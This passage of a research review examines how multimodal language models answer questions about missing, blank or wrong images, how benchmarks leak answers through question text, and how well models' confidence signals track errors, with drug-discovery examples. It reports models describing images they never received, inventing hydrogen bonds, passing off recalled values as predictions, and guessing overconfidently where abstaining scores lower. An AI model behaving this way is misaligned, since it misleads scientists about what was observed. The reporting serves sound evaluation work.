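The descriptions were detailed. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney, with its filtering units and tubules, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, with branching fibres. Gemini 3 Pro invented a molecule in answer to a chemistry question and derived its systematic name, including its three-dimensional arrangement, in four steps.

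Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, together outnumbered it. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the experiment can't show how often a model would diagnose a missing image without being told it was there. It does show which diagnoses the model gives when there is no image, and they tilt towards disease, as Ahmed and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. By the same reasoning, a model asked about a missing blot would probably describe a band, since researchers seldom publish blots without one.

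### High scores without the images

Researchers usually judge a model's vision by its accuracy on benchmarks, so Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was near the top of that range on the medical ones.

Models get some questions right without the images by guessing. MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, has 1,042 questions with five options each, so random guessing gets about 20% right. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting 20 points from both scores to account for guessing lowers that share to 57%, which is still high for a test of whether a model can read a micrograph.

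Models also differed in how much of their accuracy they kept without images, which the average doesn't show. Asadi and colleagues published counts of correct answers without images for three of the benchmarks. By those counts, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept between 63% and 75% of their accuracy, but Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest scores with images, kept only 47% to 55%. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and gained another 37 points with them, which conflicts with the paper's claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from them. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that the stronger model relied more on the images.

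The prompts for most of these benchmarks required the model to choose one of the options, so it was not allowed to object that the image was missing. The scores therefore measure how much the questions reveal about the answers, and Phantom-0 better measures how readily a model invents an image.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Because the model never saw an X-ray, it must have learned patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers, so even a score above the radiologists' on this test is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

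### Telling the model to guess

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of withholding the image from GPT-5.1. In one, they left it out without comment. In the other, they added a sentence saying that the image had been removed and asking for the model's best guess, with a reason. Both prompts gave the same information about the subject, but the model was less accurate on all three benchmarks with the added sentence. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the sentence in 23 subjects and worse in five.

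Their explanation is that a model reasons cautiously from the question's text when told to guess, but also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had the image. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model. The added sentence also told GPT-5.1 to rely on its knowledge, which could have steered it away from those patterns whether or not it had been imagining an image.

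Either way, the result matters for anyone who wants models to label inference as inference. D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* that a trustworthy system should distinguish direct observations from interpretations that draw on domain knowledge. This seems to require more than labelling the answer a model would have given anyway, because GPT-5.1 gave different answers when the request described them as guesses. A reader may therefore learn little from a label added afterwards about how the model reached its original answer.

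A developer who tunes a model for benchmark scores also has a reason to prefer a version that doesn't flag its guesses, because it scores higher. A drug company would probably lose little by requiring the flags, since a chemist's question about a new blot doesn't contain the patterns that benchmark writers leave in their questions.

### Removing the questions that give themselves away

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for fixing the benchmarks. The evaluator first tests all the models being compared on the questions without the images, then deletes every question that at least one model answered correctly. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more such questions. The evaluator then tests all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. Asadi and colleagues skipped the optional step and still removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

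| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

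B-Clean exaggerates the drop in microscopy scores. It keeps only the questions that all three models got wrong without the image, often because the wording suggested a wrong answer. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so B-Clean also deletes many sound questions by accident. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, perhaps because the wording still misled it when it had the micrograph.

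Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. The method is useful for that, and it changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, but it improves the test without changing the models. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that mirages have two sources, biases in the text and a spurious image formed inside the model. Deleting questions can only address the text biases.

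### Remembering a figure instead of reading it

Laboratory work usually supplies the image, so it matters more whether the model reads it. Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MaterialFigBENCH* with 137 textbook problems in materials science that require a figure, such as a phase diagram or a stress–strain curve. They redrew the figures and replaced the names of most materials with invented ones, so that a model could not rely on recalled facts about copper or silver. Accuracy rose from 33% for ChatGPT-4o to 56% for ChatGPT-5 in thinking mode.

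The disguise failed for iron and carbon. One problem asks how much pearlite, a layered form of steel, appears when 2.5 kg of iron containing 0.65% of an "element X" cools below 727 °C. The solution needs two values from the diagram, 0.022% and 0.76%:

2.5 kg × (0.65 − 0.022) / (0.76 − 0.022) = 2.13 kg

Every version of ChatGPT answered this correctly without using the figure. The models inferred that X was carbon and supplied the two values from memory. Yoshitake and colleagues confirmed this by attaching diagrams with the values deleted.

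Yoshitake and colleagues also tested diagrams with slightly different values printed on them, and the models used the printed values. The models could therefore read a number from a figure when it was written as text, but they relied on memory when it was missing. They did badly at measuring things in a figure, such as a distance on a phase diagram. All of them failed a question about silicon but correctly answered the same question about germanium, which used the same image. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the models had memorised facts about particular materials, though the silicon curve might also be harder to read.

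A drug company could see the same behaviour with a well-known compound. A model asked to read an IC50 off a dose–response plot might give the published value instead, which would look right and might be close to the plotted one. The hypothetical compound 17 has no published value, but the model could still give a value typical of its class.

### Images from drug discovery

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test much closer to this work, with 161 tasks on images such as blots, cell counts, plots from flow cytometry (which sorts cells by the markers they carry) and views of a compound bound to a protein. Some of the images are unpublished experimental data. Scientists wrote the questions from their own work, and the test includes only tasks where independent experts agreed on the answer or later reached a consensus. The models had to write an answer instead of choosing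 one, so they had little chance of guessing correctly.

In August 2026, the best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 26.5% of the tasks correctly. No model got more than 17% right on all three attempts. On views of protein structure, Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 33.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15.9%. The models' confidence ratings were of little help, since even the answers they rated highly were right at most 30% of the time.

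A language model sorted the failures into seven types. Between 83% and 93% were errors in reading the image, such as miscounting cells, picking the wrong lane or missing a feature. Fabricated findings made up at most 4.3%, so the models seldom invented something outright when given a real image. In one exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro listed three real hydrogen bonds in a protein and added three that did not exist.

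Those figures don't show how often models reported what they expected instead of what the image showed, because none of the seven types covers that error. In one clear case, GLM-4.6V was asked which features on a map of a DNA ring were at least 600 base pairs long. It chose one because such features are typically that long, although it could have measured them on the map. The cause of an error makes little difference to someone relying on the report, because a miscounted plate and an expected value are both recorded as observations.

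Lau and colleagues then let the models run code to crop, enlarge and measure the images. If they tested a model with more than one set of tools, the table gives the better result.

| Model | Image only | With image tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 49.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 35.2% |
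| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% |

The images had not changed, so most of these models evidently had the knowledge to interpret far more than they had extracted without tools. Although the runs with tools used 10 to 432 times as much text, a company that wants a band intensity from a model should have it measure the band. Even with tools, the best model failed about a third of the tasks.

### Why scores on spectra look better

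*SpecVQA* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on 620 published spectra of seven kinds, including the NMR, infrared and mass spectra that chemists use to confirm what they have made. Gemini 3 Flash answered 78.7% of the 3,100 questions correctly, GPT-5 about 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 59%. These models are older than the ones in VIALS, so model progress can't explain the higher scores.

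The tests differ in ways that probably matter. Published spectra are tidier than working data, and many of the questions can be answered by reading a title, a label or the position of the highest peak. Two language models drafted the questions, and experts then revised them. Because one of the models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, this may have favoured the Gemini family. The grading also allowed an error of 5%. If that applies to peak positions, a model could confuse a ketone's peak with an amide's and still get the mark, because ketones absorb infrared light near 1,715 cm⁻¹ and amides near 1,650 cm⁻¹, a difference of less than 4%.

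Working out a molecule's structure from its spectra is much harder than reading off peaks. *SpecX* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three general models on this task. The best, DeepSeek-V3, identified 1.5% of molecules from a combination of simulated spectra, and none of the three identified any from experimental spectra. But these were old or small models working from text prompts, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

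To measure how having to read images affects models' scores, *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven recent models the same difficult chemistry problems with either the images or a written description of each one. When they had to solve a whole problem at once, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 scored between 6.5 and 7.7 percentage points lower with the images. Claude Opus 5, for example, fell from 61.5% to 53.8%. The other three did slightly better with the images, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained the most, at 2 points.

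The descriptions contain what a competent reader would extract from the images, so it is surprising that they helped three of the models so little. When Claude Opus 5 received the correct result of each step before starting the next, it scored 3.2 points higher with the images than with the descriptions. Its difficulty seems to lie partly in keeping track of images through a long problem, and less in seeing them.

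### Is a missing image a fair test?

The situation Phantom-0 tests, a question about an image that was never sent, can arise by accident. Asadi and colleagues point out that uploads fail, people forget attachments, and a chain of software agents can drop a file. When that happens, the model may give no sign that anything is wrong. They don't estimate how often it happens. They did notice that ordinary chat products recognised a missing image more often than the programming interfaces that companies use to build their own systems. Adding a line stating that one file was attached removed the chat products' advantage.

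The objection still has some force, because a few lines of code can check that a file arrived. But that check won't detect a wrong image, such as last week's blot or a plate from the neighbouring experiment. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tested ten open models with blank images, images from another field, and wrong images from the same field. The models answered as if the image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because human reviewers found that the automated judge overcounted such answers.

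The wording of the prompt also matters. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) imitates everyday use by pairing unrelated, blank and noisy images with a prompt that asks for a direct answer without explanation, and only the option letter if there are options. A model that follows such a prompt can hardly report that it has the wrong image. When Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to answer directly, its mirage rate doubled from 45% to 90%. A company's template that asks for only a number should therefore also allow "cannot tell from this image".

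Training can reduce the problem. Ahmed and colleagues showed models each question with the right image and with three unsuitable ones, and trained them to reject the unsuitable ones. This training, combined with an earlier step that taught the models to match questions to images, cut the mirage rates to between 3% and 18%. Wrong images from the same field remained the hardest to reject. Averaged over four training runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still accepted 24% of them, and the share of valid images it rejected rose from 3% to 15%.

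Companies that adapt a model to their own data may raise its mirage rate. In the comparison runs, training the same model only on questions with the correct images raised its rate from 45% to 96%. Adding blank images to the training data taught it to decline blanks, but it still accepted 92% of the wrong images.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

Anyone can run the basic control, which is to ask the question with the image, ask it again in a new session without the image, and compare the answers. Ben-Levi and colleagues use this comparison to label possible mirages, because a response to a real image isn't enough to tell whether the model used the image.

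Suppose a model is shown a blot and reports that higher doses of compound 17, an inhibitor of kinase K, made the band for active K fade. If it writes much the same thing without the blot, its report is not evidence that the band faded, because the model could have inferred this from what a K inhibitor should do. The report may still be true, since reasonable expectations are often correct. If the answer changes without the blot, the image had some influence, but the model may still have misread it.

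A third run can distinguish these cases. The tester substitutes a blot from the same assay in which the band is known to have stayed dark, and checks whether the model's answer matches the new image. Yoshitake and colleagues did the same kind of test with altered phase diagrams. The substitute is a harder test than a blank because it looks like the image the model expects.

Each version needs several runs, since models often give different answers to the same image, as the repeated attempts in VIALS show. The tester should not tell the model that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess, which suggests that telling the model would make it look less able to answer from the text than it is.

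The results on absent images come from models of late 2025 and from open models, many of them small. VIALS and ChemArgus cover newer models, but they always supply the image or its description, so they don't measure how often those models would answer without it. The existing results also don't show a consistent trend that could be used to predict newer models' rates. The mirage rate was 45% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 28% for the 72-billion-parameter version, but Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones. A company choosing a model now would have to run the control on its own images.

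## How does a model express uncertainty, and where does each method fail?

A model can read a blot correctly, label its conclusion as an inference and still attach the wrong confidence to it. People gauge a model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to its words, asking it to rate its confidence as a number, comparing its answers to a repeated question, or letting it decline to answer. All four methods give some information about which answers are wrong, but in the studies from 2025 and 2026 they give little for new molecules, and none shows whether a value the model recalls came from a measurement.

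### The probability of a word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate, and software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer to a question Q:

P(answer | Q) = p(w₁ | Q) × p(w₂ | Q, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | Q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Token probabilities are most useful when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared them with models' stated confidence on 2,487 US medical exam questions. Token probabilities had the lower Brier score for every model, though the difference was small for GPT-4o, which scored best (0.09 against 0.10).

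Uncertainty is harder to measure in free text. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of only 0.36, so software usually averages over the length. Averaging doesn't help with synonyms. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". After a harmless change to the prompt, the figures become 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the combined probability of the two phrases, which both mean that the case is urgent, is still 0.60.

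Many companies can't see a model's token probabilities. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most closed models, such as GPT-5, don't provide the scores used to compute them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers at the bank BNY asked GPT-5.4 for the five most likely tokens at each position, it returned only one.

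### Turning wording into a calibrated probability

Dixon addresses the synonym problem by deciding in advance which meanings matter and which phrases express each one. Software then adds up the probabilities of the phrases for each meaning and applies a correction fitted on cases where the right probabilities are known.

Dixon tested the approach by having a model classify short market summaries as favouring risk, avoiding it, mixed or unclear. On 200 held-out records, classifications based on phrase probabilities matched a manually checked reference 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those based on probabilities the same model wrote as numbers. The 95% interval for the difference is 1 to 13 percentage points, so the advantage could be small.

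A second experiment used 520 simulated scenarios in which Dixon could calculate the exact probability of each state. Dixon fitted the correction on 240 of them and tested it on another 100. The spread of probability over the words had almost no correlation with the true uncertainty before the correction (−0.001) and a correlation of 0.74 after it. Without calibration, this spread is therefore poor evidence of uncertainty about the facts.

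The estimates were also tested for robustness to changes in presentation. When the prompt was paraphrased, the two models' estimates stayed within a preset margin in 94% and 100% of cases. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions, with no change in content, reduced these rates to 71% and 81%.

The experiments used GPT-4.1-mini and a small model from July 2024, and did not involve biology. A company could try the method on a narrow question that comes up often, such as whether an assay report shows that a compound blocks hERG, the heart channel in the compound 17 example. The company would need a few hundred cases with reliable answers and access to token probabilities. The method does not work for open-ended explanations, because nobody can list all the possible meanings beforehand.

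### Asking for a number

*Verbalised confidence* is a probability or hedging word that the model writes in its answer. It needs no special access, and anyone can read it. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) used a common two-step procedure in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. They had a model answer a medical exam question, then showed it the question with its own answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

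They measured the result by expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total. Across 2,000 questions in 20 subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth of six in calibration, at 0.094, and GPT-4o came last at 0.127. The average error across models ranged from 0.041 for questions on skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a model's overall error is a poor guide to its calibration in a single subject such as pharmacology.

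These numbers look good partly because the models usually answered correctly. GPT-5 was right 91.1% of the time. If it had stated 95% confidence in every answer, its ECE over the pooled questions would have been about 0.04, even though a constant 95% doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

Harder questions reveal more of the problems with calibration. *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), tested 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished questions, some of which nobody could answer. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and correctly reports its chance of being right.

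### Stated confidence on chemistry

Early tests of models' stated confidence in chemistry gave poor results. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 gave a 1 to the only question it got right and an average of 4 to the six it got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better overall, but on hazard labels its average confidence was almost the same for correct answers (2.0) as for incorrect ones (1.83).

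In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), models graded students' chemistry answers and stated how sure they were of each grade. For two versions of Qwen3-80B, the stated confidence had a worse Brier score than the model's average accuracy would have had if it were stated for every grade. The reasoning version was right 77.5% of the time and scored 0.187, while stating 77.5% every time would have scored 0.775 × 0.225 = 0.174 (lower is better). The version without extended reasoning scored 0.240, compared with 0.203 for stating its average accuracy.

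The test closest to drug discovery is in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, October 2026). It gave seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, between 30 and 1,000 molecules with their measured values, then asked them to predict the value for 150 other molecules and state a standard deviation for each prediction. The datasets covered how readily a compound dissolves in fat compared with water, potency against the enzyme BACE-1, and potency against a coronavirus enzyme. A screen found no significant sign that the models had memorised any of the datasets.

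The predictions were often good. With 30 examples, Sonnet 5.5's error on the fat–water measure was 0.60, against 1.17 for TabPFN, a model designed for tables of data. The stated uncertainties were much less informative. Their rank correlation with the actual errors, which would be 1 if larger uncertainties always came with larger errors, was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46.

Uncertainty estimates from conventional prediction programs ranked errors about as badly, so this is a weakness of uncertainty estimates for molecules in general, but it is still a problem for someone choosing which predictions to verify in the laboratory. The prompt required the measured value to fall within one stated standard deviation about 68% of the time, but Busch and colleagues didn't test whether it did. A "±0.3" from one of these models therefore helps only to rank predictions roughly by expected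 error, and its size hasn't been checked.

### What does "likely" mean?

Most drafts contain hedging words instead of numbers. To score them, a researcher has to choose a number for each word, and that choice can change whether the model appears calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) spaces its verbal categories at equal intervals between 0 and 1. On a five-step scale, "likely" might count as 0.75. Suppose a model calls ten compounds likely to be active and seven of them are. The model is close to calibrated if "likely" means 0.75, but overconfident if the reader took it to mean 0.9.

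A model's wording may also follow habits of style. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. Scientists write "these results suggest" about both strong and weak findings, and a model trained on their papers could copy the phrase in both cases.

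Stated confidence may still be informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier work in which models tuned on human feedback stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities, the reverse of what Bentegeac and colleagues found. The results evidently depend on the model and on how the researcher asks. The same paper reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. It also cites evidence that a model's internal signal of correctness is separate from the signal behind its stated confidence. If so, a model's internal state could contain useful information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't convey.

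### Comparing repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. Counting different sentences would exaggerate the disagreement, because two sentences can mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured disagreement between meanings. In the version that Pawar and colleagues use, software sorts N answers into K groups of the same meaning and calculates

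SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose someone asks a model ten times how the invented compound 17 kills tumour cells. Six answers say in various ways that it blocks kinase K, three say that it damages DNA, and one says that it stops cells from dividing by disrupting their internal skeleton. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

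If all ten answers meant the same thing, the entropy would be 0. Ten different meanings would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten differently worded versions of one answer would also give 2.30 if the software didn't group answers by meaning.

The method fails when a model repeats an error. If all ten answers say that compound 17 blocks kinase K and it really damages DNA, the entropy is 0 and the model looks certain. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect a subset of hallucinations, the arbitrary ones that change from one attempt to the next. They call these confabulations. (Confusingly, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for errors that persist through every rewording of the question.)

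Models often repeat the same error when asked a question again. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model produced identical text in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading test. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by meaning, using models up to GPT-5.4 and seven sets of questions, several of them financial. For 39% to 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations, depending on the set, all the answers had the same meaning, so the entropy was 0.

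For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. Some of this failure came from how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues' software converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough. On a task of reading amounts from handwritten cheques, this gave an AUROC of 0.50. A version that used the degrees of similarity without grouping the answers reached 0.77. The groups must have hidden differences between answers, probably different amounts in otherwise identical sentences. Drug-development answers would run the same risk, since "an IC50 of 40 nM" and "an IC50 of 400 nM" differ by one character.

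Token probabilities revealed some of the repeated errors, but 21% to 56% of these errors, depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than a typical correct answer. Combining the two signals gave the best result in nearly half of the comparisons, and no method was best in all of them.

When models predict molecular properties, agreement between repeated answers seems to reflect memorisation more than accuracy. Busch and colleagues asked for each prediction three times and compared the spread of the answers with the model's stated uncertainty. On ESOL, a solubility dataset that most of the models had memorised, the spread ranked the errors better than the stated uncertainty did in 24 of 42 combinations of model and number of examples. On the three datasets they had not memorised, it did so in only 8 of 126. Three answers give only a crude estimate of spread, so more repeats might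 narrow the difference.

Rewording the question can expose an error that resampling doesn't, because the error may depend on the phrasing. It won't expose an error that the model makes in every phrasing, or one that comes from the source. If ten runs all read compound 9's IC50 from a mislabelled file, they will all return the same wrong value.

### Why models seldom answer "I don't know"

A model can also abstain, either by writing that it cannot answer or because software withholds any answer below a confidence threshold. Common grading schemes discourage abstaining. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of the benchmarks developers compete on are scored this way, so a model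 that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure.

Penalising errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks changed along these lines, because they expect a few specialised hallucination tests to have little effect while the rest reward guessing. (Training a model directly on a scoring rule such as the Brier score follows the same logic.)

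Human feedback may also make models overconfident. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings learn this preference. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for its answers.

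Guessing raises a model's expected score when grading penalizes a wrong answer no more than an abstention. It is harder to say how much of a given model's overconfidence this explains, because finding out would require comparing two models trained the same way except for the grading.

Models also guess because they have gaps in their knowledge, and Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum rate for the resulting errors. Their result covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and models that developers haven't yet tuned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result doesn't apply to a model that declines to answer. It matters for drug development because an IC50 for one compound in one assay often appears in a single paper, and, as with a birthday, a model has to have memorized the value to give it exactly.

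### Splitting a claim into conditions

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) proposes deciding when to abstain by testing each part of a claim separately. A language model splits the claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true and marks the critical ones. A second, smaller model compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence and estimates how likely the sentence is to support or contradict it. The software labels the claim refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, supported if the evidence supports all of them, and "not enough information" otherwise.

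The software bases its confidence on the critical condition with the largest gap between support and contradiction, and abstains if that gap is too small. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested this with six language models and conclude that abstaining substantially reduces error at moderate coverage, where coverage is the share of questions answered. Their results on PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical abstracts, don't support this conclusion at the coverage levels they report.

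| Model that split the questions | Error when answering all | Error on the most confident 90% | Error on the most confident 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

Error rose slightly for all six models when the system declined to answer the fifth of the questions it was least confident about. These increases could be due to chance, because they are small and the models shared one evidence checker, but there is no evidence that error fell. Error did fall when the system declined many more questions.

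On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error fell from about 60% to 50% at 80% coverage. That test has a different flaw, which is that every claim in it has the same right answer. When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check, the software answered "not enough information" every time and scored 100%. The full system therefore found support or contradiction that wasn't there in about six claims out of ten, and the test couldn't show whether it would recognise a claim that the evidence did support.

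Splitting didn't help accuracy either. On PubMedQA, the system with GPT-5.2 got 35% right with splitting and 55% without. Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute the good results without splitting to earlier abstention, but these accuracy figures include every question, even those the system would have declined. The rules for combining conditions are a likelier cause. For PubMedQA, one supported critical condition is enough for a "yes" if the evidence contradicts none of the others, and the confidence also comes from a single condition. Such a system could be asked whether compound 17 is a safe and potent inhibitor, find strong evidence of potency and none on safety, and answer "yes" with high confidence.

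Splitting a claim into its conditions still helps a reviewer see which one lacks evidence. For a system that decides by itself, the weakest condition would be a more sensible basis for confidence than the strongest.

Abstention works better on the molecular predictions. Busch and colleagues kept only the half of the predictions with the smallest stated uncertainty. On the coronavirus data, with 60 or more examples, this cut the typical language model's error by 16% to 32%. It cut the error of TabPFN, a cheaper conventional program, by 33% to 51%, so a team that wants to skip some assays may do better with TabPFN.

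### No record of where a memory came from

All these methods estimate whether an answer is right. In drug development, it also matters whether anyone measured the value. A model's training text includes measured values, predicted values and typing errors, often in the same format. Training adjusts the model's parameters to predict this text, but normally does not store which document a number came from. A model that answers "40 nM" from its parameters alone therefore seems to have no record of whether the number was a laboratory result, a program's output or a typing error.

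Experiments so far establish only parts of this argument. One part is that models recall exact values when asked to predict. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Déjà Vu*, asked 22 models to predict properties of molecules from 12 datasets, some measured and some calculated from quantum chemistry. They tested for recall by looking at the digits of the predictions. If a model gets the first two digits of a value right, a guess at the third should be right about one time in ten. A much higher rate suggests that the model is recalling the published number.

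By this test, 89 of the 264 combinations of model and dataset showed recall. On FreeSolv, a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in water, one model had a median error of 0.020 kcal/mol. Most of the entries have an assumed experimental uncertainty of 0.6 kcal/mol, so a real prediction could not be that close to the measured values. For LD50, the dose that kills half the animals in a toxicity test, the number of models showing recall rose from 4 to 16 of 22 when the models had more room to reason.

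In these cases the model presents a remembered observation as a prediction, the reverse of the usual error. A reader can't tell from the answer whether the value was remembered or predicted, and accuracy that comes from memory won't carry over to a new compound. None of the models showed recall on a set of antiviral potencies released in 2025.

A model seems partly able to tell whether it is recalling a value or predicting it. In the study of stated uncertainty, Busch and colleagues compared ESOL molecules whose published value at least one model had reproduced with molecules whose value no model had reproduced. Sonnet 5.5 stated smaller uncertainties for the recalled group, but the difference between the groups was too small. Its typical error was 0.42 times the stated uncertainty for recalled molecules and 1.27 times for the others. Well-judged uncertainties would give a ratio of about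 1 for both groups.

Other research also finds that models have some information about whether their answers are correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions and could evaluate their own answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that used a model's internal activity, before it had written anything, to predict whether its answer would be correct.

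These results concern how well a model judges whether an answer is correct, and a model could do that well without being able to tell whether a value was measured or predicted. It could be as confident in a predicted IC50 that many papers repeat as in a measured one. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) is more relevant because it tested whether models could tell words they had generated from words they had been given. They usually could, provided they had read the given word correctly. But those words were in the same conversation, where the model could look them up, and it has no similar record to check for a fact absorbed in training.

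A model given a document may still rely on what it memorised. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave models text that contradicted what they had memorised, and found that the phrasing of the question could substantially change which they relied on.

Ordinary training keeps no record of which document a fact came from, but developers could change that. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) attached identifiers to training documents and taught models to cite the document a remembered fact came from. Such a citation would let a reader check whether the document reported a measurement, which the model's confidence cannot show.

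None of these studies tested whether a model can tell if a value it recalls was measured or calculated. FreeSolv would suit such a test because it lists both experimental and calculated values for its molecules, and models have evidently memorised parts of it. Without evidence that models can make this distinction, a value recalled by a model should be treated as an inference until someone finds the experiment that measured it.

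## How well do models judge what experimental evidence supports?

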